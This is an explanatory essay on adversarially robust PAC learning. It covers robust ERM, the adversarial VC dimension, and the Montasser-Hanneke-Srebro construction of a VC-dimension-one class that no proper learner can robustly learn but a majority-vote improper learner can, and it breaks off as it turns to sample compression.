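# Why adversarially robust learning of VC classes can require improper learners

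## The learning problem, and what was believed about it by 2018

In statistical learning theory, adversarially robust learning means learning a classifier that stays accurate even though someone may tamper with its inputs. In the usual example, changes to an image's pixels that are too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate neural network mislabel it. Such altered images are called adversarial examples. Theorists want to know how many labelled examples an algorithm needs to learn a classifier that resists these changes, and which kinds of algorithm can do it at all.

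For ordinary classification, with no adversary, the main answers date from the 1970s and 1980s. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers determines whether the class is learnable, and any learnable class can be learned by choosing the member that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. With an adversary, this method is not always enough. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that some very simple classes cannot be learned by any algorithm that must output a member of the class, but can be learned by an algorithm that may output other classifiers. The theorem surprised people because of what work from the previous year had made plausible.

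### Perturbations and robust risk

An unknown probability distribution P generates labelled examples (x, y), where x is an input from a set X and y is its label, either +1 or -1. The learner receives n examples drawn independently from P and must output a classifier, a function that assigns a label to every input in X.

The adversary enters through a perturbation map U, a rule that assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs the adversary may put in its place at test time. For images a common choice is

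U(x) = { z : |z_i - x_i| ≤ r for every pixel i }.

If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and r is 8, then U(x) contains every picture that differs from x by at most 8 levels at each pixel, which is an enormous number of pictures even for a thumbnail. The general theory does not depend on this choice of U. Montasser and colleagues require only that U(x) is never empty, so U could also describe small rotations of an image or respellings of the words in a spam message.

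A classifier h fails on the example (x, y) if at least one input in U(x) gets the wrong label from it. The robust risk of h is the probability of failure on a random example:

R_U(h) = Pr over (x, y) from P [ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

When U(x) contains only x, this is the ordinary error rate. The formula counts an error if the classifier mislabels some perturbation in U(x), so one mistake is enough. A classifier that labels all but one of a billion perturbations correctly still gets the example wrong, because the adversary will choose the one it mislabels.

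The attack happens only at test time, so the training inputs are unaltered draws from P. (Attacks on the training data, known as poisoning, are a different problem.) The learner also knows U, so in principle it can list every perturbation of every training input. The difficulty is that it does not see the perturbation sets around inputs it did not draw.

The standard definition of success comes from a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and that now goes by the name of probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. Fix a class H of classifiers, whose members go by the name of hypotheses. The robust version asks for a learner with the following property. For every accuracy ε and every failure probability δ there is a sample size n such that, whatever the distribution P, with probability at least 1 - δ the learner's output has robust risk at most

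(the lowest robust risk in H) + ε.

This is the agnostic setting, in which no hypothesis needs to be perfect. In the realizable setting, the guarantee only has to hold for distributions P where some hypothesis in H has zero robust risk, and the learner's output must have robust risk at most ε. Realizability is a stronger assumption here than in ordinary learning, because the perfect hypothesis must be correct on all of U(x) for almost every x. For example, the perturbation sets of a positive and a negative example cannot overlap. An impossibility proof is therefore most striking when it holds even in the realizable setting.

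In both settings, the sample size n cannot depend on P. A learner does not count as a PAC learner if it eventually does well on each distribution but no single sample size is enough for all of them.

### VC dimension and ordinary learning

Without an adversary, the number of different labellings a class can produce determines whether it is learnable. The simplest example is the class of thresholds on a line. For each number t, the hypothesis h_t labels x with +1 if x ≥ t and -1 otherwise.

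A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label that set in every possible way. Thresholds shatter any single point, because a threshold t to the left of the point labels it +1 and one to the right labels it -1. They cannot shatter a pair a < b, because no threshold labels a with +1 and b with -1. The VC dimension of a class, written d, is the size of the largest set it shatters, so thresholds have d = 1. If a class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite. The name refers to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis.

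Finite VC dimension has a consequence that is stronger than it looks. A class that fails to shatter any set of size d + 1 might still, one would think, produce nearly all of the 2^n labellings of a large set of n inputs. It cannot. Sauer's lemma bounds the number of labellings by

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For fixed d this is a polynomial in n. Thresholds meet the bound exactly, with n + 1 labellings of n points. A class with d = 3 can label 100 inputs in at most 166,751 ways, out of roughly 10^30 conceivable ones.

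This count is the reason why the obvious algorithm works. Empirical risk minimization, or ERM, outputs a hypothesis in H with the fewest errors on the sample. Take the realizable case, where ERM finds a hypothesis with no sample errors at all, and ask how such a hypothesis could still be bad. Imagine drawing 2n examples and dealing them at random into a training half and a checking half. A hypothesis whose true error exceeds ε will usually make at least εn/2 mistakes in the checking half. It misleads ERM only if every one of its mistakes landed there and none in the training half, and for any fixed pattern of mistakes on the 2n examples the chance of that is at most 2^(-εn/2). By Sauer's lemma there are at most (2en/d)^d patterns to worry about. A polynomial times a shrinking exponential goes to zero, and it does so once n is of order

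(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

A similar argument covers the agnostic setting, with ε² in the denominator. Finite VC dimension is also necessary, because if H shatters arbitrarily large sets, a distribution can be spread over such a set so that the learner can only guess the labels of inputs it has not seen. The classical upper and lower bounds on the number of examples are both linear in the VC dimension (*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, 2023).

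### Robust ERM, proper learners and improper learners

The natural way to adapt ERM to the adversarial problem is to count robust errors instead of ordinary ones. Robust ERM outputs a hypothesis in H that makes as few robust errors as possible on the sample. A hypothesis makes a robust error on an example (x, y) if it gives some z in U(x) a label other than y. Adversarial training, in which engineers fit a neural network to attacked versions of its training images, is an approximate form of robust ERM.

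Robust ERM for thresholds can be done by hand. Let U(x) be the interval from x - r to x + r. A threshold t is safe on a positive example x if t ≤ x - r and safe on a negative one if t > x + r, so in the realizable case robust ERM only has to place t between the negative and positive examples, keeping a distance of r from each group.

ERM and robust ERM are both proper learners, meaning that they always output a classifier in H. An improper learner may output any classifier, but its robust risk must still come within ε of the best in H. A typical output is a majority vote of classifiers in H. For example, if H consists of intervals on the line, labelled +1 inside and -1 outside, then the majority vote of [0, 2], [4, 6] and [0, 6] is positive on two separate intervals and so is not in H.

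Learning theorists had reasons to use improper learners long before anyone studied adversarial examples. One was that an improper learner can be faster. A three-term DNF formula is an OR of three ANDs over some number of true/false variables. In 1988 Pitt and Valiant showed that finding such a formula to fit a sample is in general as hard as colouring a graph with three colours, a problem for which nobody expects a fast algorithm. But every such formula can be multiplied out into an AND of clauses, each an OR of three variables or negated variables. A learner can quickly find a formula of this second kind by starting with all possible clauses and removing each one that a positive example violates. The result need not be equivalent to any three-term formula, so the learner is improper. It needs more examples than ERM over three-term formulas would, because it searches a larger class.

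The other reason is statistical. When there are many labels, or the loss is more general than a count of wrong labels, ERM can fail on a problem that another learner solves. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz gave an example with many labels in 2014. Their example uses a large finite set of inputs. For each subset A containing half of them, the hypothesis h_A labels inputs inside A with the name of A and inputs outside A with a star. If a proper learner has seen only stars, it must still output h_B for some half B of the inputs, and unless it has seen most of the inputs labelled with a star, B will probably include many of them. An improper learner can answer with a star everywhere and switch to h_A once the name of A appears in the sample. If A has high probability, its name soon appears, and if A has low probability, a star is nearly always the right answer. The number of examples a proper learner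 needs therefore grows with the number of inputs, while the number this improper learner needs does not.

With two labels and no adversary, ERM learns every learnable class. Adversarial learning also has two labels, but its loss depends on what h does over all of U(x). Montasser and colleagues point out that, for this reason, one cannot in general rewrite it as ordinary learning with a modified class or loss. It belongs to the broader family of learning problems, which Vapnik described in 1982, where ERM has no general guarantee.

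### The case for robust ERM in 2018

The argument for robust ERM relied on another class of functions. For each hypothesis h in H, let L_h be the function that takes a labelled example (x, y) and returns 1 if some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise. The set of these functions is the robust loss class. Its members return 0 or 1, so it also has a VC dimension, written v here to distinguish it from the VC dimension d of H.

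If v is finite, the classical theory gives uniform convergence for the robust loss class. For a large enough sample, the share of sample examples on which h fails (its sample risk) is close to its true robust risk for every h in H simultaneously. Robust ERM needs this to hold for every h because it uses the sample to choose its hypothesis, and could otherwise choose one that did well on the sample by chance. Suppose the sample risk and true robust risk differ by at most ε/2 for every h in H. Then the true robust risk of the chosen hypothesis is at most its sample risk plus ε/2. Its sample risk is no higher than that of the best hypothesis in H, which is at most ε/2 above that hypothesis's true robust risk. So the chosen hypothesis has true robust risk within ε of the best in H.

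Everything then depends on v. In ordinary learning, L_h only indicates whether h(x) differs from y, so v equals d. For thresholds with the interval attack, v also equals d, which is 1. As t moves from left to right past n fixed labelled examples, each example changes status once, from safe to unsafe if it is positive and from unsafe to safe if it is negative. At most n + 1 patterns of failure can therefore occur, which gives v = 1.

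Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, worked this approach out in general. They replaced each hypothesis h by a corrupted version with three possible outputs. The corrupted version gives +1 where h is +1 on all of U(x), gives -1 where h is -1 on all of U(x), and elsewhere gives a special symbol that counts as wrong whatever the label. Learning h against the adversary is then the same as learning its corrupted version without one. They called the VC dimension that results the adversarial VC dimension (it is the v of the last two paragraphs) and proved that robust ERM succeeds with a sample of order

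(v log(v/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Cullina and colleagues mainly applied this to halfspaces, the classifiers that split p-dimensional space with a flat boundary. Halfspaces have VC dimension p + 1, and they proved that v is also p + 1 for every attack that moves the input by a bounded distance in one of the usual norms, including the maximum pixel change above. A halfspace is safe on an example exactly when the example is on the correct side of the boundary and more than r away from it. With a suitable scaling, this signed distance is a linear function of the p + 1 numbers that describe the halfspace. For n examples, the lists of n signed distances that halfspaces can produce therefore lie in a subspace of dimension at most p + 1, and the adversary only subtracts r from every entry. If n exceeds p + 1, there is a vector w perpendicular to that subspace, and one can choose its sign so that no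 list, after the subtraction, has the same pattern of signs as w. Some pattern of failures therefore never occurs, so the robust loss class does not shatter the n examples.

An adversary may even lower the dimension v. If it can change one coordinate without limit, a robust halfspace has to ignore that coordinate, so v drops by one.

So robustness does not increase the worst-case bound for halfspaces. Cullina and colleagues also found that this does not hold for every class. Let the inputs be the points of a p-dimensional grid with integer coordinates, and let each hypothesis label a single grid point +1 and all others -1. No hypothesis labels two points +1, so d = 1. Let the adversary move every coordinate by at most 1. Now take p examples, all labelled -1, where the i-th example has -1 in position i and 1 everywhere else. A hypothesis whose positive point has only zeros and ones as coordinates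 fails on the i-th example exactly when the point's i-th coordinate is 0. If that coordinate is 1, the two points differ by 2 in position i, which is farther than the adversary can move. The 2^p choices of zeros and ones therefore give all 2^p patterns of failure, so v is at least p while d stays at 1, for any p.

In 2018 this seemed to be a problem of speed. Cullina and colleagues concluded that an adversary can slow convergence to the best hypothesis, and robust ERM still works eventually because v is finite for each fixed grid. The example is also easier to learn than its dimension suggests. Every hypothesis in the class fails on every positive example, because it labels only one point positive and all of that point's neighbours negative. A hypothesis can therefore do worse than the best one only if its positive point is next to negative examples with non-negligible probability. A proper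 learner can avoid this without looking at the sample. If it picks the point at random from a box with s grid points on each side, its expected excess risk is at most (3/s)^p for any P. A huge v therefore removes the usual guarantee for robust ERM, but does not by itself show that proper learning is hard.

Cullina and colleagues define a class as learnable only if robust ERM itself succeeds, so their paper does not consider other learners. A year later, Montasser and colleagues wrote that every earlier method they knew of for guaranteeing robust performance on new data relied on uniform convergence, either of the robust loss or of some substitute for it. Nobody seems to have claimed as a theorem that robust ERM was always enough, but there was no evident reason to look for other learners, since ERM had always been enough for ordinary binary classification.

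### Finitely many perturbations

Another result of that year concerned adversaries with a limited menu. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, assumed that U(x) contains at most k inputs for every x. They treated training as a zero-sum game between learner and adversary and built on an algorithm that Feige and co-workers had published in 2015, which combines a regret-minimizing strategy with repeated calls to ordinary ERM. What comes out is a mixture, a weighted random choice among several hypotheses. The sample size in their bound is of order

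(d k log k + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

whereas the earlier analysis had covered only finite classes and had ε to the fourth power in the denominator. In the journal version Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) restated the leading term as kd times a power of log(kd) slightly above 3/2.

A mixture of hypotheses is generally not in H, so this learner was already improper, but it used a mixture for computational reasons. Montasser and colleagues observe that the analysis still relies on uniform convergence and would justify plain robust ERM just as well.

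For a single robust ERM, Sauer's lemma shows that the dependence on k is at most logarithmic, much weaker than k log k. A set of n examples has at most kn perturbations in total, and the labels that h gives to these inputs determine which of the n examples it fails on. By Sauer's lemma, H can label the inputs in at most (ekn/d)^d ways, so there are at most that many patterns of failure. If the robust loss class shatters the n examples, then 2^n ≤ (ekn/d)^d. Solving for n shows that the VC dimension v of the robust loss class is at most of order d log k (for k of at least 2). Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, credits Attias and colleagues with the corresponding sample bound for one run of robust ERM in the realizable setting, which is of order d log k / ε up to further logarithmic factors.

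This bound is less reassuring when k is large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and an adversary that can shift each of them by up to 8 levels in either direction has about 17^3072 options. The bound is still finite, but it multiplies the VC dimension by the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is around 12,500. If the inputs are real numbers, as theorists normally assume, k is infinite and the argument gives no bound.

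### Gaussian data

The most widely discussed result of 2018 was less encouraging. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared how many examples ordinary and robust learning need on one specific kind of data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in p dimensions centred at yθ, where θ is an unknown vector of length √p, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ of order p^(1/4), which for large p is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate.

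One example is nonetheless enough for ordinary learning. Given a single training input x with label y, the learner sets w = yx and classifies new inputs by the sign of their inner product with w. The signal adds up over the p coordinates while the noise largely cancels, so the error rate is at most 1% with high probability.

An adversary who can move every coordinate by r can shift the inner product by r times the sum of the absolute entries of w. After one example these entries consist mostly of noise of size σ, so the shift is around r · p · p^(1/4), while the signal is only of order p. The classifier therefore fails for r well above p^(-1/4). Averaging over n examples shrinks the noise in w to σ/√n per coordinate, and the signal exceeds the shift again once n is of order r²√p. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice as long as r is at most 1/4. They also proved that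 with about r²√p / log p examples or fewer, every learning algorithm has expected robust error close to one half, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves.

For constant r, robust learning needs roughly √p examples where ordinary learning needs one. This holds for improper learners too, because the lower bound covers every function from samples to classifiers. The result is consistent with the halfspace theorem of Cullina and colleagues, whose guarantee must hold for every distribution and already allows for a sample proportional to p. Gaussian data are an unusually easy case in which ordinary learning needs far fewer examples than that, and robust learning needs more than ordinary learning but still far fewer than p. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), a follow-up, showed that in the same model one labelled example is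 enough for robustness if the learner also has enough unlabelled inputs.

Schmidt and colleagues studied a second kind of data in which the form of the classifier does matter. Every coordinate is +1 or -1 and agrees with the label slightly more often than chance. Learners that must output a linear classifier again need many more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. Learners that can round each coordinate to +1 or -1 before applying a linear rule do not need the extra examples, because rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. The resulting classifier is not linear, so these learners are improper for the class of linear classifiers. The paper presents the result as a fact about this kind of data and the nearly black-and-white handwritten digits it resembles, so the wider question of proper and improper learners received little attention.

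In their experiments, networks that resisted attack on the training images did much worse under attack on new ones. Montasser and colleagues took this as a hint that robust risk measured on a sample might approach its true value less reliably than ordinary error does. Neither the Gaussian theorem nor the experiments could settle the question for PAC learning, where the class is fixed and the distribution is arbitrary.

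By the end of 2018, a finite v was known to be sufficient, and v was known to be finite for halfspaces and for perturbation sets of bounded size. But v can exceed d by any amount, and Sauer's lemma does not guarantee that v is finite when the perturbation set is infinite. Ordinary learning requires only a finite d. Is that still enough when an adversary may replace x with anything in U(x), and if so, does robust ERM learn the class?

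## A class of VC dimension one that defeats every proper learner (2019)

Montasser and colleagues proved that a finite VC dimension d is still enough for robust learning, but that robust ERM and every other proper learner can fail, even in the realizable setting and for a class of VC dimension 1. Their proof builds the class explicitly, and most of it can be checked by hand. The construction works for balls in any number of dimensions, even on a line with the interval attack, where robust ERM can learn thresholds.

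### Private points

The construction starts with a whole number m and 3m points on the line, far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. If r is 1, the points can be 3, 6, 9 and so on. We call these points the centres and the sets U(x) around them the balls, which on a line are intervals. In all the hard problems below, every example is a centre with the label +1.

Each hypothesis corresponds to a different string of 3m zeros and ones, with one digit for each ball. Wherever the string has a 1, the hypothesis labels one point in the corresponding ball -1. It labels all other inputs +1, including all the centres. No two hypotheses share a point that they label -1, which is possible because there are only 2^(3m) strings and each ball contains infinitely many points.

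The class cannot shatter two inputs. To shatter z and z', it would need one hypothesis that labels both -1 and another that labels z with -1 and z' with +1. Both hypotheses label z with -1, but z is private to at most one hypothesis. So the VC dimension d is at most 1, and it is exactly 1 because the class can label any single private point either way.

A hypothesis fails on a centre exactly when it has a private point in the ball around that centre, meaning its string has a 1 for that ball. Every string of zeros and ones corresponds to a hypothesis, so every pattern of failures on the 3m centres occurs. The robust loss class thus shatters all the centres, so v is at least 3m while d is 1. Since m can be arbitrarily large, v cannot be bounded in terms of d alone.

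Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, credits Cullina and colleagues with the first example of such a gap, the class of single grid points described above. The hypotheses in that class fail on every positive example, so they are useless for a realizable problem with positive labels. With private points, for any selection of balls, some hypothesis is correct throughout each selected ball and fails on all the others.

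### Making every hypothesis fail somewhere

The gap between d and v is enough to make robust ERM fail. Suppose P is uniform over the 3m centres and the sample contains at most half of them. Some hypothesis has a private point in every ball whose centre is not in the sample, and in no other ball. It makes no robust errors on the sample, so robust ERM may output it, but its true robust risk is at least 1/2.

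A proper learner can avoid this failure by always outputting the hypothesis for the all-zeros string, which labels everything +1 and so never fails on a positive example. To defeat all proper learners, Montasser and colleagues keep only the hypotheses whose string contains exactly m ones. Each remaining hypothesis fails on exactly m of the 3m balls and is correct everywhere in the other 2m. Removing hypotheses cannot raise the VC dimension, so d is still at most 1. The robust loss class still shatters any m of the centres, because the rest of a hypothesis's private points can lie in the balls around the other centres.

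Each choice of 2m centres gives a hard distribution P, which is uniform over those centres and always assigns the label +1. The only hypothesis in the class with zero robust risk is the one whose private points all lie in the m balls that P never uses. The problem is therefore realizable, but the learner does not know which 2m centres P uses.

This problem is unusual because the correct label is always +1, and the learner has this information before it receives any data. It is also given the class and the perturbation map, so it can list the balls on which each hypothesis fails. But every hypothesis it may output fails on m balls, and it has to choose one for which those balls have zero probability under P.

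Now give the learner m examples. Suppose the 2m centres come from a random draw in which every choice is equally likely, and let q be the number of distinct centres in the sample, so that q is at most m. Every set of 2m centres that includes the q seen ones is still equally likely after the learner has looked at the sample. Each of the 3m - q unseen centres therefore belongs to P with probability

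(2m - q) / (3m - q) ≥ 1/2,

with equality when q = m. The learner outputs a hypothesis that fails on m balls. If it has seen the centre of such a ball, the centre certainly belongs to P. If it has not, the centre belongs to P with probability at least 1/2. On average, then, the hypothesis fails on at least m/2 of the 2m centres that P uses. Each of these has probability 1/(2m), so

average robust risk ≥ (m/2) / (2m) = 1/4.

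This average is over the choice of centres as well as the sample. Because it is at least 1/4, at least one choice of 2m centres gives the learner an expected robust risk of at least 1/4.

PAC learning requires a low risk with high probability, so one more step is necessary. Let p be the probability that the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8. Since the risk is never more than 1, its expected value is at most

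p · 1 + (1 - p) · 1/8.

This has to be at least 1/4, which gives p ≥ 1/7. With m examples, then, every proper learner faces some realizable distribution on which its robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. (The constant could be better. No hypothesis in this class has robust risk above 1/2 on these distributions, and putting 1/2 in place of 1 gives p ≥ 1/3. The theorem only needs some fixed positive number.)

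### The case of six balls

When m is 2, there are six balls and 15 hypotheses, one for each pair of balls. For example, the hypothesis h_34 assigns -1 to one private point in ball 3 and one in ball 4, and +1 to everything else. Each ball belongs to five pairs and so contains five private points. P is uniform over four of the six centres, and the learner sees two examples.

Suppose the examples are the centres of balls 1 and 2. The two balls that P does not use are then among 3, 4, 5 and 6, which leaves six equally likely pairs. Robust ERM must choose a hypothesis that is safe on balls 1 and 2. There are also six of these, and all fit the examples equally well, so let it choose h_34.

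| Balls that P does not use | Number of cases | Balls in P where h_34 fails | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 | none | 0 |
| one of 3 and 4, one of 5 and 6 | 4 | one | 1/4 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | two | 1/2 |

The expected risk is (0 + 4 · 1/4 + 1/2) / 6 = 1/4, the value from the general argument. By symmetry, it is the same for the other five safe hypotheses. A learner that ignored the sample and chose h_13 would certainly fail on ball 1 and would fail on ball 3 half the time, for a higher expected risk of 3/8.

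There is also a one in four chance that both examples are the same centre. The sample then reveals only one of the balls that P uses, and even a sensible choice has expected risk 3/10. Averaged over both cases, the lowest expected risk a proper learner can achieve from two examples is 21/80, slightly more than 1/4.

### One class for all sample sizes

So far there is a separate class for each m, and each of these classes can be learned. The six-ball class is finite, so robust ERM learns it with enough examples. To rule out proper learning at every sample size, Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for all m into one.

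For each m = 1, 2, 3, ..., Montasser and colleagues take a new block of 3m centres, with all the balls in all the blocks disjoint, and build the class H_m on it as before. H is the union of these classes, except that each hypothesis in H_m also labels the centres of all the other blocks -1. Without this change, a hypothesis from H_5 would label everything in block 2 with +1, so a proper learner could choose it and be perfectly correct on any hard problem there. With the change, the hypothesis is wrong on every example from another block, even without an adversary, and choosing it can only increase the learner's risk.

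The joined class still has VC dimension 1. Each private point still gets -1 from only one hypothesis, so the class cannot shatter any pair that contains a private point. Two centres in the same block always get the same label. Two centres in different blocks never both get +1, because each hypothesis gives +1 only to the centres of its own block. Every hypothesis gives +1 to all other inputs.

By the earlier argument, for any proper learner and any sample size n, there is a distribution on the block with m = n such that some hypothesis in H has zero robust risk, but the learner's robust risk after n examples exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. So no sample size is large enough to guarantee a proper learner a robust risk of at most 1/8 with a failure probability below 1/7.

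Without an adversary, a proper learner needs only one example to be accurate on these hard distributions. That example identifies the block, and every hypothesis from that block labels all of its centres correctly. No fixed number of examples is enough for robustness.

The proof requires nothing of the learner except that its hypothesis come from H. It therefore applies to robust ERM with any tie-breaking rule, and to methods that add a complexity penalty or replace the count of robust errors with a smoother loss, as engineers usually do when they train networks. It also applies to randomized learners, since the lower bound of 1/4 holds for each of their random choices. More computing power would not help, nor would knowing the complete list of possible distributions. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) treats the failure of all proper learners as the stronger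 part of the 2019 result. It is stronger because it rules out finding a better way to choose from the class, which would have been the natural thing to try if only robust ERM had failed.

### What a larger sample can do

Montasser and colleagues write that proper learning can fail here "even with an unbounded number of samples". This is true in the PAC sense, but each hard distribution P has finite support, so a proper learner can eventually succeed on it. On a block of size m, the support contains 2m inputs. Once all of them have appeared in the sample, only one hypothesis in H makes no robust errors, so robust ERM finds it and has zero robust risk. In the six-ball example, this takes 25/3 draws on average (about 8.3).

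Robust ERM can reach a small error without a sample that contains every centre. It fails only on centres missing from the sample, and a given centre is missing after n draws with probability (1 - 1/(2m))^n, which is at most e^(-n/(2m)). About 2m ln(1/ε) examples therefore bring the expected robust risk down to ε, which is roughly 4m examples for a risk of 1/8.

Robust ERM succeeds on any one of the hard distributions once it has enough examples, and the number it needs is roughly proportional to m. PAC learning fails because m is unbounded in H, while the definition requires a single n that works for all distributions. The first example identifies the block, so the learner could work out from it how much data it needs, but the definition doesn't allow the sample size to depend on the data.

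Montasser states the same result in terms of averages, saying that the expected robust risk of a single robust ERM does not in general go to zero as n grows. For the class built here, the distribution must change with n for this to hold, because each sample size has its own bad distribution and a larger sample would be enough for that distribution.

### The missing classifier

The classifier that labels every input +1 has zero robust risk on every hard distribution. It is not in H, because every hypothesis in H has private points that it labels -1.

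The constant classifier, which always answers +1, is at least as good as every member of H on any distribution. The inputs that a hypothesis in H labels -1 are isolated points, so every ball also contains inputs it labels +1. Each hypothesis therefore fails on every example whose true label is -1, and may also fail on some positive examples. The constant classifier fails only on the negative ones. An improper learner can therefore output it without looking at any data and meet the PAC requirement for H in both the realizable and agnostic settings, although no proper learner can learn H from any number of examples.

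As in Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's example with many labels, the sample gives no reason to prefer one member of the class over many others, but a proper learner must still choose one.

Adding the constant classifier "always +1" to H would let a proper learner succeed by outputting it. The VC dimension would rise from 1 to 2, because two centres from different blocks could then both get +1. But this repair requires knowing which classifier is missing. With another class, that classifier might be much harder to describe, and the definition of proper learning doesn't provide a way to find it. A majority vote among hypotheses with different private points produces the same labels without anyone having to identify the missing classifier, and the learner in the next section is based on this idea.

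### Is the class too artificial to matter?

Nobody would choose to train a classifier from H. Its members are correct almost everywhere and wrong only at isolated points that a bookkeeping rule places among the balls. It is reasonable to ask whether the theorem matters for classes that people use.

The adversary is the standard one, which moves an input by at most a fixed distance. The isolated points in the construction are unusual but not essential. On any one block, each private point could become a small region, as long as the regions of different hypotheses do not overlap. Each input would still get -1 from at most one hypothesis, and the rest of the proof for that block would stay the same. The hypotheses would then classify ordinary inputs correctly but make errors in small regions nearby, which is how people usually describe a neural network with adversarial examples.

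The arrangement of the errors is the more important peculiarity of this class. Every hypothesis has to be vulnerable in a third of the balls, and for every set of that many balls, some hypothesis has to be vulnerable in exactly those. Knowing that a hypothesis is safe in some balls must also give little information about whether it is safe in the others. By contrast, once a halfspace is safely on the right side of enough examples, its behaviour on the others is heavily restricted, which is why v equals p + 1 for halfspaces and robust ERM works.

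The objection matters little for the theorem itself. The classical result about ERM covers every class of finite VC dimension, including very strange ones, so nobody has to ask whether a class is natural before relying on it. The corresponding hope for robust learning was that some proper learner would work for every class of finite VC dimension, and a single counterexample, even a peculiar one, refutes that. But the construction gives no evidence about how common the problem is, so it does not show that proper learning fails for most classes, or for any particular class in practical use. Montasser and colleagues say only that one should consider the possibility of a gap when studying a given class, and they leave the case of specific neural networks open.

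The counterexample shows that a bound on d alone does not justify robust ERM for a given class and adversary. One needs something more, such as a bound on v.

### The cost of k perturbations

The same construction also gives a lower bound when the adversary has only finitely many options. The proof for a block of size m never uses most of the points in a ball, only the centre and the private points. So let U(x) for each centre x consist of these points alone. A given ball belongs to the strings that have a 1 in its place and m - 1 further ones among the other 3m - 1 places. It therefore contains C(3m - 1, m - 1) private points, and together with the centre this gives

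k = 1 + C(3m - 1, m - 1)

perturbations for each centre.

| m | Balls | Hypotheses | Private points per ball | log₂ k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 15 | 3,003 | 1,001 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 30 | 30,045,015 | 10,015,005 | 23.3 |

The number of perturbations, k, grows exponentially in m but is at most 2^(3m), the number of binary strings of length 3m, so m is at least (log₂ k)/3. Since m examples are too few for any proper learner, the number of examples a proper learner needs grows at least in proportion to log k, even though the VC dimension stays at 1. If k is infinite, so is the bound, which recovers the impossibility theorem.

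The bound also grows as the allowed error ε shrinks. Suppose we add one more centre on which no hypothesis in the block fails, and give it all but a fraction of order ε of the probability. Only about that fraction of the sample then comes from the hard balls, so the learner needs on the order of log(k)/ε examples to see enough of them.

For the colour images of 32 by 32 pixels from earlier, log₂ k is around 12,500, and the space has room for thousands of disjoint balls. By the count above, there is a class of VC dimension 1 on these images for which no proper learner can guarantee a robust risk of 1/8 with high probability from 4,000 examples. Without an adversary, one example would be enough for any proper learner on the distributions that cause this failure.

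When Montasser and colleagues derived the log k lower bound in 2019, they did not know whether a proper learner could come close to it. Their own sample bound of roughly log k was for an improper learner. The earlier count using Sauer's lemma shows that plain robust ERM, which is proper, succeeds with a sample that grows only logarithmically in k. For classes of VC dimension 1, the upper and lower bounds therefore agree in their dependence on k, and a proper learner needs on the order of log k examples in the worst case. Improper learners can avoid this dependence, since the 2019 improper learner also has a sample bound that does not depend on k.

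## Learning the same classes by compression and voting (2019)

No hypothesis in the six-ball class is robust on all six balls, but a majority vote of any three distinct hypotheses is. For example, the majority vote of h_12, h_13 and h_23 gives each input the label that at least two of them assign. Any point that h_12 labels -1 is private to h_12, so h_13 and h_23 both label it +1, and the majority label is +1. The same holds for the private points of h_13 and h_23. The vote therefore labels every input +1, so it is the constant classifier missing from the class.

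Each of the three voters does poorly alone, with robust risk 1/2 when P is uniform over the centres of balls 1 to 4. Both h_12 and h_13 fail on ball 1 because each has a private point there. The vote is still correct on ball 1 because these private points are different inputs, so at most one voter is wrong at any single input.

This works so easily only because of the private points. In another class, different hypotheses may make the same errors, and a vote would repeat them. Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner can still find a suitable vote for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map. They used sample compression, an older idea, to show that the vote does well on new examples as well as on the sample.

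### Sample compression

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced sample compression in an unpublished 1986 manuscript. A compression scheme consists of two rules. The first picks k examples from any sample that some hypothesis in H fits. The second turns those k examples into a classifier, which must label the whole sample correctly. The number k is the size of the scheme, and it must not depend on the size of the sample.

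For intervals on a line, a scheme of size two is enough. The first rule keeps the leftmost and rightmost positive examples, and the second rule outputs the interval between them. All the other positive examples lie inside this interval and all the negative ones lie outside, even if there are a million of them. (If there are no positive examples, the first rule keeps any negative one, and the second rule answers -1 everywhere.)

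Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any class with such a scheme is learnable, and asked whether every class of finite VC dimension has one. Sally Floyd and Warmuth found schemes of size log₂|H| for finite classes, and schemes of size d for classes that, like thresholds, meet the bound in Sauer's lemma exactly. Some classes of VC dimension d need at least d examples, so a smaller size is not possible in general. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) attributes this lower bound to Floyd and Warmuth. *Agnostic Sample Compression Schemes for Regression* (2018) lists ten papers that made partial progress on Littlestone and Warmuth's question.

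Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) answered this question in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* by constructing a scheme for every class of finite VC dimension d. The scheme's size depends only on d but can be exponential in it. They left open whether a size proportional to d is always possible, and *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (2026) still cites the exponential size as the result for binary classes.

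### Why compression limits robust risk

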